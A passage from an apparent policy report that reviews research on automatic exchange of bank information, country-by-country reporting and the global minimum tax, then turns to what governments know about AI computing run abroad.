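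A haven can join automatic exchange without doing much to enforce the rules. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues cite a peer review that rated 36% of 101 jurisdictions noncompliant or only partially compliant. In research that Parrinello summarises, strong enforcement in a haven raised the amount of money returning from it by up to 73%, while havens with weak enforcement saw no response.

### Why the United States stays outside

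The United States has not joined the Common Reporting Standard, and it receives more data under FATCA than it provides. Some of its agreements don't require it to send anything, and the reports it does send cover income such as interest and dividends but not account balances. American banks also don't have to identify the people behind company accounts for this purpose (Godar and Vergara 2026, *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*). A Mexican investor could therefore hide a Miami account from the Mexican tax authority by holding it through a Delaware company.

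The United States acknowledges in its reciprocal agreements that it should provide equivalent information. The Obama administration asked Congress for the necessary legislation, but Congress did not pass it. The United States has little to gain from joining, because it already gets data on its own taxpayers, and membership would impose costs on American banks and might drive away foreign deposits. No other government can threaten it with anything as strong as the 30% withholding.

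Latin America has the most at stake, since its residents keep an estimated 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. Godar and Vergara calculate that automatic exchange could cover 76% of the region's offshore wealth, but only 44% without American reports.

### Deposits in tax havens

Most early studies used banking statistics, which give the total deposits that residents of one country hold in another. Researchers could compare, for example, French deposits in Jersey before and after exchange began, using pairs of countries without an exchange agreement as a control. Such studies found that foreign deposits in havens fell by 12% to 35%, according to a summary by Boas, Collin and colleagues.

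A fall in deposits doesn't show that people started paying tax. Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2023), in *Automatic for the (tax) people*, found that households accounted for most of the decline, but some of them moved deposits to havens outside the exchange. Economic Policy's *Tackling tax evasion*, a summary of this research, adds that the shift appeared only among havens that publish a detailed breakdown of their depositors. Deposit figures also leave out shares and bonds, and if a shell company in the British Virgin Islands owns an account, they attribute the money to the British Virgin Islands rather than to the country where the company's owner lives.

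### What happened in Denmark

Boas, Johannesen and colleagues could study individuals because the Danish tax authority gave them access to the reports it receives from foreign banks, about 650,000 a year. They linked the reports to tax returns, wealth records and international bank transfers.

To measure how much money came home, they compared transfers from havens to Denmark that came from the recipients' own accounts with those that came from unrelated people or firms, such as wages or fees. The two had moved in parallel from 2005 to 2012. After the G20's announcement in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by about 150% relative to the others. The recipients' reported wealth increased by the full amount of the transfers, with no matching fall in the foreign wealth they declared, which suggests that they had been hiding the money. Almost all of the effect came from the richest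 1%.

Other people left their money abroad but began to declare it. The number of Danes declaring foreign financial income rose from about 15,000 in 2015 to almost 50,000 in 2020. The timing suggests that exchange caused the rise, since declarations jumped in 2016 for accounts in countries that began reporting with that year's data, and in 2017 for accounts in countries that began a year later. But most of the new declarations were for small amounts.

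The researchers and the tax authority also ran an audit experiment on taxpayers whose foreign banks had reported clearly more income than the taxpayers had declared. They audited 543 people, made up of nearly all of the 100 with the largest gaps and a random sample of the rest. From these audits, they estimated that 78% of taxpayers with such gaps had underreported their income.

Together, the estimates suggest what happened to wealth that Danes would otherwise have kept hidden in accounts in their own names:

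| Outcome by 2019 | DKK billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brought back to Denmark | 13.2 | 44% |
| Still abroad, newly declared | 6.0 | 20% |
| Undeclared, but visible in bank reports | 3.6 | 12% |
| Still hidden | 7.3 | 24% |
| Total | 30.1 | 100% |

Researchers found that automatic exchange closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap. The most uncertain number is the total wealth people would have hidden without the exchange, because nobody can observe it. The researchers checked their total against an older estimate for 2007, based on global investment statistics, and got almost the same figure.

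They also tested whether foreign banks report all their Danish customers. They identified 20,383 people who had made transfers to or from their own foreign accounts in both 2019 and 2020, and who must therefore have had an account at the end of 2019. The tax authority could find a matching bank report for only 48% of them. Some of the gap is due to poor matching, since the authority can link just 68% of all incoming reports to a particular person. If banks had reported everyone, about 68% of this group should have had a match as well. The share that banks apparently failed to report is therefore

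(68 − 48) / 68 ≈ 30%.

These accounts held only about 17% of the group's foreign wealth, so they were probably smaller than average. Some owners may have used loopholes, and some banks may not have known that a customer had moved to Denmark.

Even when banks do report, the data works less well across borders than at home. Danes evaded tax on at least 16% of the income that foreign banks reported, while an earlier Danish study found a rate of less than 1% for domestic reporting. Denmark can fine a Danish bank for sending unusable data but can do little about a bank in Singapore that does the same. A home regulator that relied on reports from foreign cloud operators would probably have the same problem.

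### Beyond Denmark

The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore tax evasion by wealthy people fell by a factor of about three in ten years. This figure is less certain than the Danish one because it extends results from Denmark to the rest of the world. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues warned in an earlier summary of their work, *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* (2024), that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports might benefit less.

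South African residents have more than a million foreign accounts, worth over $80 billion. Johannesen and colleagues found that the foreign financial income people declared roughly doubled when exchange began, but foreign banks reported about twice the new amount. Taxpayers had little reason to worry, because failing to declare foreign income raised a typical recipient's chance of an audit correction by only about one percentage point. People who did declare foreign income were more likely to face an audit, presumably because their returns looked more complicated.

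France and Switzerland combined the threat of exchange with leniency for people who came forward. Davoine, Le Guern Herry and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital* that the number of French taxpayers declaring foreign financial income rose more than eightfold from 2012 to 2018. About 45,000 households revealed €32 billion through a disclosure programme that offered lower penalties. It is hard to say how much of this was due to exchange alone, because French courts were also convicting people named in a leak from the bank HSBC.

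*The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (Baselgia, 2023) estimates that exchange led about 107,000 taxpayers in Switzerland to use an amnesty and disclose 35.2 billion francs. Those who came forward after exchange began tended to be less wealthy than earlier participants, possibly because the richest evaders had better ways to stay hidden. The effect may have been unusually large because Swiss tax officials had previously received no bank reports.

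Godar and Vergara estimate that offshore wealth stayed at around 7% of the world's household financial wealth throughout 2001–2023. Automatic exchange seems to have made much of this wealth visible to tax authorities without reducing the amount that people keep abroad. How much is visible remains disputed. *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2026) uses totals from national tax authorities and estimates that the standard covers between 38% and 93% of offshore wealth, depending on the country.

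### Where hidden money went

Some of the money that left havens went to the United States, according to studies reviewed by Boas, Collin and colleagues. The American share of offshore wealth has risen while Switzerland's has fallen. Automatic exchange can't be the only reason for this shift, because Switzerland's share has been declining since 2006.

Other owners bought assets that banks don't report. About $45 billion, or roughly 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, went into British property, according to Parrinello. The dentist could do the same by selling her shares and buying a flat in London.

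She could also buy a second citizenship, which some countries sell for as little as $100,000. If she used the new passport to convince the bank that she lived in that country, the bank would send its report to the wrong government. After countries introduced such schemes, the deposits that their residents appeared to hold in havens rose by about 50%.

Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied how loopholes in the rules worked in practice, using leaked records of about 4,500 customers and 37,000 accounts at a bank in the Isle of Man. The bank itself did not have to report 81% of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries. That duty fell on investment funds, trust companies and other firms, some of which the customers controlled. Bomare and Collin estimate that 32% of accounts went unreported because of loopholes, and found that customers at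 greater risk of exposure tended to close their accounts early.

### Extending the rules to crypto and property

The original standard also left out most crypto-assets, such as bitcoin. The OECD has since created the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, which requires crypto exchanges and similar businesses to identify their customers and report their transactions. Tax authorities then send the data to the customers' home countries. A person who keeps coins in a private wallet and trades directly with others may still have no intermediary to report those trades.

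A revised version of the Common Reporting Standard extends to certain electronic money, digital currencies issued by central banks, and funds or derivatives that invest in crypto. It also requires banks to report more detail about each account, including whether the customer has provided a valid statement of tax residence.

The crypto framework is at an early stage. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Reporting Rules Committed to by 75 Countries, OECD Says* reported that 75 jurisdictions had promised to adopt it. The United Kingdom has required businesses to collect the data since January 2026 and is one of 48 jurisdictions that plan to start exchanging it in 2027, according to Vixio's *Crypto Firms in 48 Jurisdictions Face New Tax Reporting Rules*.

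Other countries are running later. The OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2025) listed Switzerland for 2027, but in November 2026 the Swiss government approved 57 partners for exchanges starting in 2028, according to Faridi's *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting* (2026). Australia was still consulting on draft legislation for both the crypto framework and the revised standard in October 2026, according to the Australian Treasury's *Crypto asset tax transparency* (2026). The United States is aiming for 2029, according to FinTech Global's *The CARF deadline crypto firms cannot afford to miss*.

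Governments have also prepared an agreement to exchange whatever records they already have on real estate ownership and income. It would not require banks or other businesses to report in a standard format, so a country with incomplete land records would have little to send.

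## Has country-by-country reporting reduced profit shifting?

Multinationals shift close to 40% of their foreign profits (those booked outside the headquarters country) to tax havens, according to estimates cited in Garcia-Bernardo, Janský and Zucman's *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting by US Multinational Companies?* (2026). The estimates are several years old, so they are of little use for judging recent changes.

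*Income Shifting Aggressiveness and the Regulatory Environment* finds that multinationals' income shifting grew more aggressive from about 2003 to 2012, became clearly less so by 2018–20, and has picked up modestly since. The decline started several years before companies filed the first country-by-country reports, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 2016 would credit the reports with a change that was already under way.

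### How researchers isolate the effect

Most studies look at a group's effective tax rate, which is its tax divided by its profit before tax. Researchers usually take these figures from Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts. The invented software group from the section on reporting owes €27 million on a profit of €295 million, a rate of 9%. That rate would rise if the group stopped moving profit to low-tax country B.

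One method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at corporate groups that have to report with the change at those that don't. Suppose the average tax rate fell from 28% to 27% at reporting groups after 2016, and from 28% to 26% at smaller ones, in a period when many countries cut their corporate taxes. The estimate would then be that reporting kept the rate one percentage point higher than it would otherwise have been. The method assumes that the average rate would have changed by the same amount at both sets of companies without reporting, which is doubtful if something else affected only the large ones.

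The other method, regression discontinuity, uses the €750 million revenue threshold. A group with revenue of €760 million has to file and one with €740 million doesn't, but the two should otherwise be similar. If effective tax rates jump at the threshold, reporting is the likely cause. This method tests cause and effect more convincingly, but it provides little evidence about a group with revenue of €50 billion, and it can mislead if companies adjust their revenue to stay below the threshold.

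### Effective tax rates rose, mostly at the less aggressive groups

Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, applied both methods to groups based in the European Union. In 2016–2018, effective tax rates at groups that had to report rose by 1–2 percentage points relative to those at groups that did not. If the reporting groups had shifted less profit to low-tax countries, the profits of their subsidiaries there should have fallen. Joshi found no significant change in those profits over the three years, though there were signs of a decline in shifting from 2018.

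*The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger 2019) applied difference-in-differences to more than 11,000 companies from almost 100 countries. Effective tax rates rose by about one percentage point, and by more at companies whose risk of detection had increased most. Subsidiaries' profits also became less sensitive to local tax rates, which suggests less profit shifting.

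But the companies didn't pay more tax in total. Hugger suggests that they may have cut back their business and used up losses from earlier years. For example, a group that earns €100 million and pays 20% owes €20 million. If its rate rises to 21% but its profit falls to €95 million, it owes €19.95 million.

Much larger effects appear close to the threshold. *Effects of Corporate Transparency on Tax Avoidance* (Tuinsma, De Witte and colleagues, 2023) compared EU groups with revenue within about €184 million of the €750 million threshold. It found that reporting raised effective tax rates by 5 to 6 percentage points, relative to an average of 26% for non-reporting groups. There was no such jump at the same revenue level before 2016.

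The result comes from only 760 observations. The simplest calculation gives an estimate of 5.4 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could be close to zero. The estimate becomes much more precise once the researchers adjust for permanent differences between companies. Joshi's threshold comparison also gave 5 to 6 points, again with a wide margin of error.

Tuinsma and colleagues then divided the groups by how much tax they had paid before 2016 and whether they had known subsidiaries in tax havens:

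| Effective tax rate before 2016 | Haven subsidiaries | Change due to reporting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Above median | No | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Above median | Yes | −0.5 (not significant) |
| Below median | No | +6.2 |
| Below median | Yes | +1.5 (weakly significant) |

Groups with low tax rates and haven subsidiaries, the main target of the policy, barely responded. Tuinsma and colleagues explain this with a cost-benefit model in which reporting raises the chance of detection for every group. The added risk is enough to deter groups that gain modestly from avoiding tax, but a group that saves a great deal through a haven still gains overall.

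The one-point and six-point estimates can both be right. Tax authorities probably already knew the very largest groups well, so they learned less from those groups' reports than from the reports of groups just over the threshold. The averages of 1–2 points are more useful for judging the policy as a whole. Tuinsma and colleagues also estimate €26 billion a year in extra tax by multiplying six points by the profits of all the reporting groups in their sample. This applies an estimate for the smallest reporting groups to all of them, and the result is hard to reconcile with Hugger's finding that total payments didn't rise.

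### Staying below the threshold

Some companies seem to have avoided country-by-country reporting by keeping their revenue below the €750 million threshold. *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting* (Hugger, 2025) estimates that, after reporting began, about 28% more companies than expected had revenue at 90–100% of the threshold, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Private companies and those that avoided more tax were especially likely to be in this range.

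A company can stay below the reporting threshold by delaying a sale to the next financial year, selling a division or splitting in two, but its motive can't be determined from the data. The revenue of the Taiwanese electronics maker HTC fell from 233% of the threshold to 93% after it sold large parts of its business to Google in 2017, and it is unlikely to have sold them to avoid reporting. *Could Country-by-Country Reporting Increase Profit Shifting?* (Doeleman, Langenmayr and Schindler, 2024) describes a rough calculation by Hugger in which holding back revenue costs the average company about as much as complying with the reporting rules. This would explain why only companies already near the threshold do it.

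Joshi, and Tuinsma and colleagues, tested for the same pattern among EU groups and found none. Hugger argues that Joshi's test used too wide a revenue band to detect companies clustering just below the €750 million threshold. If Hugger is right, the large estimates near the threshold may be somewhat too high. Companies that avoid a lot of tax would have clustered just below it, which would lower the average tax rate there and make the groups above look more compliant by comparison. A developer close to a compute threshold could similarly end a training run early to stay below it.

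### American and Japanese groups

Evidence from outside Europe is less encouraging. In *The effect of U.S. country-by-country reporting on U.S. multinationals*, Nessa, Persson and colleagues (2025) used confidential American tax records from 2011–2018, which are more complete than company accounts in a commercial database. Using several methods, they found no evidence that American groups shifted less profit or moved real business activity in response to reporting.

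There are two plausible reasons. American groups already described their foreign subsidiaries to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on another form, so the new report largely repeated what the agency knew. The United States also sends the reports to fewer countries than most governments do, so foreign officials learned less about American groups than about others. Another difficulty is that Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% at the end of 2017, as Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues describe. This reduced the gain from shifting profits just as the reports were starting to circulate.

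*Tax-Motivated Transfer Pricing and Country-by-Country Reporting* (Hasegawa, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2026) looks directly at the prices companies charge within a group. A Japanese parent can move profit abroad by selling goods too cheaply to a subsidiary in a country with lower taxes. The study uses Japanese customs records for 2014–2019, which give the value and quantity of each export. It compares what companies with a subsidiary in the destination country charged for a product with what other companies charged for the same product in the same country and year.

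Companies exporting from Japan charged 0.13% less in countries where they had a subsidiary for every percentage point by which Japan's tax rate exceeded the destination's. Most studies of other countries have found stronger effects, between 0.22% and 0.65%. The test of whether reporting changed this pricing used a smaller sample of 1,233 companies whose worldwide revenue was known. Their prices were 0.14% lower per point of tax difference when they had no duty to report, and a further 0.17% lower per point once they did.

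By these estimates, a company that exports ¥10 billion of goods to its subsidiary in a country where the tax rate is ten points lower would have underpriced the goods by about ¥140 million without the reporting duty and by ¥310 million with it. The change relative to 2015 was already visible in 2016 and had roughly doubled by 2019.

Hasegawa and colleagues found no evidence that reporting reduced mispricing, and some evidence that mispricing increased. But customs records cover only goods, not royalties, interest or service fees, and the price for using a patent is usually easier to manipulate than the price of a machine part. Japanese companies could have shifted less profit through those payments while shifting more through goods.

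### How reporting could increase shifting from high-tax countries

*Could Country-by-Country Reporting Increase Profit Shifting?* by Doeleman, Langenmayr and Schindler, in its 2026 revision, offers one explanation for the Japanese result. In its economic model, a group has one subsidiary in a high-tax country, one in a low-tax country and one in a tax haven. The group chooses how much profit to move to the haven from each of the other two.

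Every euro of profit a multinational group shifts saves tax but adds two kinds of cost. Planning costs pay for the lawyers and consultants who justify an artificial price. Audit costs are the staff time, paperwork and disputes that result from an inspection. Each additional euro shifted adds more to both costs than the one before.

Without country-by-country reports, officials see only the subsidiary in their own country. The group therefore makes a separate decision for each country. In the simplest version of the model, the profit it shifts out of a country is

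P = (t − t₀) / (c + a),

where t is the country's tax rate, t₀ is the haven's rate, and c and a determine how quickly planning and audit costs rise.

With the reports, officials in both countries can see the group's total haven profit, T, but can't tell where it came from. They audit more intensively when T is high. An extra euro in the haven then raises audit costs in both countries, wherever the euro came from. The group shifts profit out of the high-tax country until the tax it saves on the last euro equals the added cost:

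t(high) − t₀ = c × P(high) + 2a × T

The same equation holds for the low-tax country. Adding the two gives the total, and subtracting one from the other gives the difference:

T = [t(high) + t(low) − 2t₀] / (c + 4a)

P(high) − P(low) = [t(high) − t(low)] / c

With reports, the group shifts less profit in total, because 4a replaces a in the denominator. But the difference between the amounts shifted out of the two countries grows, because its denominator falls from c + a to c. Since profits in the haven now attract attention, the group concentrates its shifting in the country where each euro shifted saves the most tax.

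Suppose the tax rates are 30%, 15% and 5%, which the researchers consider realistic. The amounts below are invented to show the two possible outcomes:

| Profit shifted out (€ million) | Without reports | With reports, audit costs low (a = 0.1c) | With reports, audit costs high (a = 2c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tax country | 300 | 264 | 340 |
| Low-tax country | 120 | 66 | −200 |
| Total reaching the haven | 420 | 330 | 140 |

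When audit costs are low, both countries keep more profit. When audit costs are high, the haven loses two-thirds of its profit, but the high-tax country loses €40 million more than before. The negative number means that €200 million flows into the low-tax country, which has become a substitute haven. At these tax rates, the high-tax country is worse off whenever a is more than 1.5 times c.

Doeleman and colleagues studied the effect of reporting on 45,327 subsidiaries of 5,840 multinationals for 2012–2021, leaving out American groups. They classified each subsidiary as high-tax or low-tax by comparing its country's rate with the median for its own group. Compared with subsidiaries of groups that didn't report, annual profits after reporting began rose by 0.37% of assets at low-tax subsidiaries, but fell by 0.81% at high-tax subsidiaries and by 1.45% at subsidiaries in havens. The effect on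 profits changed from positive to negative at a tax rate of about 24%.

From these results, the researchers estimate that Germany lost 1.8% of the corporate tax it had collected from the affected companies, while Hungary gained 0.2%.

This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Researchers who pooled all countries outside the havens would have combined gains in some with losses in others and found little change. A corporate group's overall tax rate would rise only slightly, because the profit that left the havens went partly to low-tax countries. Because Japan has high taxes, the model predicts more mispricing there.

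The evidence for the model is weaker than its fit suggests. In the main comparison, the results for high-tax and low-tax countries lose statistical significance when the researchers control for company size and national income, or when they combine all of a group's subsidiaries in each country. More than three-quarters of the "haven" observations are from Belgium, and none are from the Caribbean. Hugger found the opposite in a smaller sample, where the share of profits in high-tax countries increased. The model is a good reason to look at countries separately, but it isn't yet an established explanation of what happened.

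Groups can also make their reports look better by changing where they keep assets and staff instead of where they report profits. Joshi, Markle and Robinson (2026), in *Private Country-by-Country Reporting and the Misalignment between Profits and Economic Activity*, studied subsidiaries whose profits were low for the amount of business they did. According to Doeleman and colleagues' summary, the gap narrowed after reporting began because those subsidiaries reduced their fixed assets, while their reported income stayed the same. Doeleman and colleagues also cite research which found that European groups closed subsidiaries in tax havens and added staff and investment in European countries with favourable tax regimes. In both cases, an official who compares profits with employees and assets would see an improvement, even though the high-tax country may have gained no revenue and lost some investment.

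### Faults in the data

Most studies of the effects of country-by-country reporting don't use the reports themselves, which are confidential. They usually use Orbis, a database of company accounts, which has large gaps in places where companies don't have to publish accounts, including many tax havens. *Quantifying Profit Shifting* (Ledyaeva, 2025) cites an estimate that researchers could trace only 17% of multinationals' worldwide profits in Orbis for 2012.

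Ledyaeva compared the Orbis database with the anonymous totals that the OECD publishes from country-by-country reports. The two sources were broadly similar for the world as a whole but showed opposite trends for some countries. Orbis covered European havens fairly well but missed much of the profit in other havens. The average profit for a pair of countries, such as German groups' profit in Ireland, was 2.4 times as high in the OECD data as in Orbis in 2016, and 1.4 times as high in 2020. Profits also responded less to tax rates in Orbis, so studies that rely on it may understate changes in shifting.

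The OECD totals have different faults, including double-counted dividends. Suppose a factory earns €100 million, pays €25 million in tax and sends the remaining €75 million to a holding company, which passes it on to another. If both holding companies count the dividend as profit, the group appears to have earned €250 million and paid 10% of it in tax, instead of 25%. The countries with the holding companies also look like tax havens with large untaxed profits. Researchers who did not correct for this would overestimate profit shifting.

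Stateless income causes a similar problem. Some partnerships have no tax residence because the law taxes their owners instead. Their profit appears in the report under a code for "no country", with little or no tax beside it, even if the owners paid the full rate at home. Other profit reported this way really has escaped tax everywhere, and readers can't tell the two apart from the report's table.

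Parent companies in Ledyaeva's data on profitable companies also came from more countries over time, 19 in 2016 and 39 in 2021. An increase in recorded haven profits over those years could simply mean that more governments had supplied data.

### How tax authorities use the reports

A report can deter a company only if someone is likely to act on it. The European Court of Auditors found in 2021 that tax authorities were underusing the information. Doeleman and colleagues say this was partly because the authorities lacked adequate systems for analysing risk. Officials at two finance ministries told the researchers that they mainly looked at how much profit a group reported in tax havens, because that number is easy to find and use.

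Tax officials don't always challenge a company's haven structure when it reports high profits in havens. Before country-by-country reports existed, only 18% of the transactions that Danish officials targeted were with havens, according to research cited by Doeleman and colleagues. Officials in high-tax countries may prefer to correct prices on transactions with other high-tax countries. Companies are less likely to fight those corrections, and the two governments usually have a procedure for settling disputes.

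Governments may also have an incentive to let other countries analyze the reports. In Doeleman and colleagues' model, if only one of two countries uses the reports, multinational groups always shift less profit out of the other country, while the country that pays for the analysis may gain or lose. A high-tax country might therefore pass the reporting law but make little use of the data. No study cited here shows that any government has done this deliberately.

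Better information might help officials trace the profits. Doeleman and colleagues suggest that governments also exchange the master file, since it describes how a multinational group is organised and how it sets internal prices. Governments would first need to standardise the file, and tax authorities that struggle with one table per company may not be able to process a much longer document.

### Publishing the reports

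Campaigners have long argued that companies would respond more to public reporting than to confidential reporting. Since 2014, the European Union has required banks to publish some country-by-country figures, including turnover, profit and tax. A 2021 study by Overesch and Wolff compared EU banks with banks not subject to the rule and found that effective tax rates rose only at banks that had to disclose activities in tax havens. According to Hugger, an early version of the study put the overall increase at 2.5 percentage points.

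This is nearly the reverse of what Tuinsma and colleagues found for confidential reports, which had little effect on low-taxed groups with haven subsidiaries. They see the contrast as a reason to make the reports public. But the banks' reports also gave tax authorities new information, so something other than bad publicity may have changed the banks' behaviour. Joshi, Outslay and Persson, who also studied EU banks, found no robust rise in effective tax rates. Hugger reports that in their study, the banks' financial subsidiaries shifted less profit, while their non-financial subsidiaries, which the rule didn't cover, shifted more.

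A 2021 EU directive extends publication to other industries. It covers groups with revenue above €750 million, including foreign groups with a large enough presence in the EU, for financial years starting from June 2024. Most companies therefore have to publish their first report by the end of 2026. They must give separate figures for each EU country and each jurisdiction on the EU's lists of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, but can combine figures for the rest of the world. If country B were outside the EU and not on a list, the invented software group could combine B's €195 million profit with its results from Japan and Brazil, and readers might never notice that the group had five employees in B.

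Australia passed its own law in 2024, covering financial years that start in or after July 2024. It applies to groups with worldwide income of at least A$1 billion and at least A$10 million from Australia. They must publish separate figures for Australia and about 40 listed jurisdictions, including Singapore and Switzerland. A European group may therefore have to disclose more about its Swiss profits under the Australian law than under the EU directive.

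Some companies may have responded to the EU directive before they had to publish anything. *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026) finds that effective tax rates rose by 5–8 percentage points at companies under heavier media scrutiny after the EU announced the directive in 2021. At banks, which the directive exempts, rates fell by more than 7 percentage points, according to the study's summary. The fall is surprising, since banks already had to publish similar figures. The researchers point to changes in attention from the media and campaigners as part of the explanation.

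The timing makes these results hard to interpret. A few days after the EU's announcement, G7 finance ministers agreed on a 15% minimum tax with the same revenue threshold. Companies that expected to pay it had a second reason to give up their tax haven structures.

### What the minimum tax adds

More than 130 jurisdictions had backed the minimum tax by the end of 2021, and the first countries began to apply it in 2024. If a large group pays less than 15% in some country, governments can charge a top-up tax to make up the difference. The country with the low-taxed profit can collect it first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can split it.

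Working out the exact tax rate in every country takes a lot of accounting, so the rules contain a temporary shortcut that uses the country-by-country report. A group can skip the full calculation for a country if any of these conditions holds:

- The report shows revenue below €10 million and profit below €1 million there.
- Tax from the financial accounts, divided by the profit in the report, reaches a set rate. This was 15% in 2024, 16% in 2025 and 17% in 2026.
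- The profit in the report is no higher than an allowance based on the group's wages and tangible assets there.

The invented group pays 25% in its home country and in country A, so it passes the second test in both. In country B it has paid €2 million on a profit of €195 million and fails all three tests. It would owe roughly €27 million in additional tax, minus a small allowance for its five employees and their equipment.

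This makes the report more important than it is in an ordinary audit, where officials may use it only to decide what to investigate. A wrong profit figure can now excuse a group from the full calculation, so to qualify for the shortcut, groups have to take the figures from acceptable financial accounts, which gives them less choice of data than they otherwise have.

In January 2026 the Inclusive Framework, the body of countries that oversees the reporting standard, agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from two of the three ways of collecting the tax. The United States had argued that it already had a minimum tax on foreign profits. If the invented group were American, country B could still charge it the €27 million, but if B chose not to, country A could no longer claim a share. The American tax might recover some of the money, but it lets groups pool their foreign income,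 so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another. American groups must still file country-by-country reports.

### Disclosure or the rules that followed

The minimum tax can't explain the effects found in the first years of reporting. Joshi's and Hugger's results run to 2018 and Doeleman and colleagues' data ends in 2021, before the minimum tax took effect. According to Hugger, no other relevant reform from the same OECD project used the €750 million threshold during the period he studied. The increase of 1–2 percentage points in effective tax rates is therefore probably due to disclosure, though it is smaller than governments had hoped, and total tax payments did not rise.

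Critics of the confidential reports had expected them to have a weak effect. According to the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy, they argued that most avoidance exploits gaps in the international tax system that reporting doesn't close. A company whose arrangement is legal can often keep using it after officials have seen it. The minimum tax, by contrast, reduces what the company gains from the arrangement. At the model's tax rates, moving a euro of profit from the high-tax country to the haven saves the group 25 cents. If the group must pay at least 15% in the haven, the saving falls to 15 cents, and moving a euro from the low-tax country saves nothing.

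Under the minimum tax, a group still saves 15 cents on each dollar of profit it shifts from a country with a 30% rate to one with a 15% rate. If Doeleman and colleagues are right that country-by-country reporting pushed groups towards this kind of shifting, the minimum tax will do little to stop it.

The effects of these policies will be harder to separate from now on, because groups with annual revenue above €750 million are now subject to confidential reporting, the minimum tax and, in many cases, public reporting, while smaller groups are subject to none of them. If researchers find a jump in tax rates at that threshold, they won't be able to tell which policy caused it.

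## What do governments already learn about computing used abroad?

Governments know roughly as little about AI computing abroad as tax authorities knew about multinationals' foreign business before country-by-country reporting. Researchers have estimated who runs the world's data centres, export officials know where some chips went, and the European Commission receives information about the largest models. None of these sources gives a home regulator a breakdown of its developers' computing by country.

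### Territory and nationality

A government needs a legal basis to demand records about a data centre abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, discuss two bases that international law recognises. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

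Suppose an American developer rents chips from a Norwegian company in a data centre near Oslo. Norway can make demands of both companies because the computing happens in Norway. The United States can question the American developer but has no comparable power over the Norwegian operator. If Microsoft ran the data centre, US officials could question Microsoft as well.

The United States could therefore order its developers to file compute reports no matter where their chips are. The operator's nationality affects whether the US government could also get a third-party report to compare with the developer's figures.

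The United States and China already have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored in other countries. But a government may not get the data it requests. The host country may have a conflicting claim, and Richardson and colleagues note that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the governments.

### Who runs data centres outside the United States

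To estimate how far the nationality principle might reach, Richardson and colleagues built a dataset of 775 data centre projects in 123 countries, excluding the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. When the tool returned nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed all the data by hand and recorded 26 details about each project, including who operated it.

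The projects, some only planned, represent $360 billion of investment. Few owners publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough stand-in for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
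| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but many of the most expensive. In 26 countries, all the investment that the researchers could link to an American or Chinese operator was American. In eight others, it was all Chinese. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa each had more than $10 billion of projects for which the researchers could identify no American or Chinese operator.

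The large share of projects without a known operator makes the totals uncertain. If American companies ran all of those projects, their share of investment would be 84% instead of 48%. If those projects resembled the others, it would be about 75%. The study's figure of 53% for the share of investment run by foreign companies includes Chinese companies' data centres in China, which aren't foreign-run.

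Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. The US government could then have a legal claim over

54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

of the total, through either territory or nationality. This is a loose estimate. Synergy's figure comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that big technology companies use, while the 48% measures money spent or promised on a broader mix of projects. Information about China is also scarce, so the study probably understates the computing that Chinese companies run.

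Two features of the dataset limit its use for AI policy. The search question about "sovereign" projects may have favoured projects that governments promoted over ordinary commercial data centres. The researchers also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before companies announced the largest AI campuses in the Gulf.

Even a complete version of this dataset would describe the operators but not their customers. A home regulator would need to know whether a data centre that Microsoft runs in Sweden serves OpenAI, a Swedish bank or thousands of small firms.

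### Counting cloud regions

The OECD has a method for comparing countries' AI computing that uses cloud companies' public information. It counts cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that a company sells as a single location, such as Amazon's in Frankfurt. For each region, it checks whether customers can rent AI chips there and whether those chips are powerful enough to train models or only suitable for running finished ones.

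This method is easy to repeat, and it shows which countries have no suitable public cloud at all. But it counts a region with 500 chips the same as one with 50,000. It also leaves out data centres that developers build for themselves, such as xAI's, even though some of the largest training runs take place in them. It can't show who rents the chips, because cloud companies don't publish their customer lists. Richardson and colleagues add that an earlier academic map of cloud chips assigned data centres by location alone, so it attributed an American company's data centre in Germany to Germany.

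### The US export rule of November 2026

Export controls give the US government information that researchers can't get. Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project for which they had chip information used American-designed chips. The United States claims authority over such chips even after they leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence.

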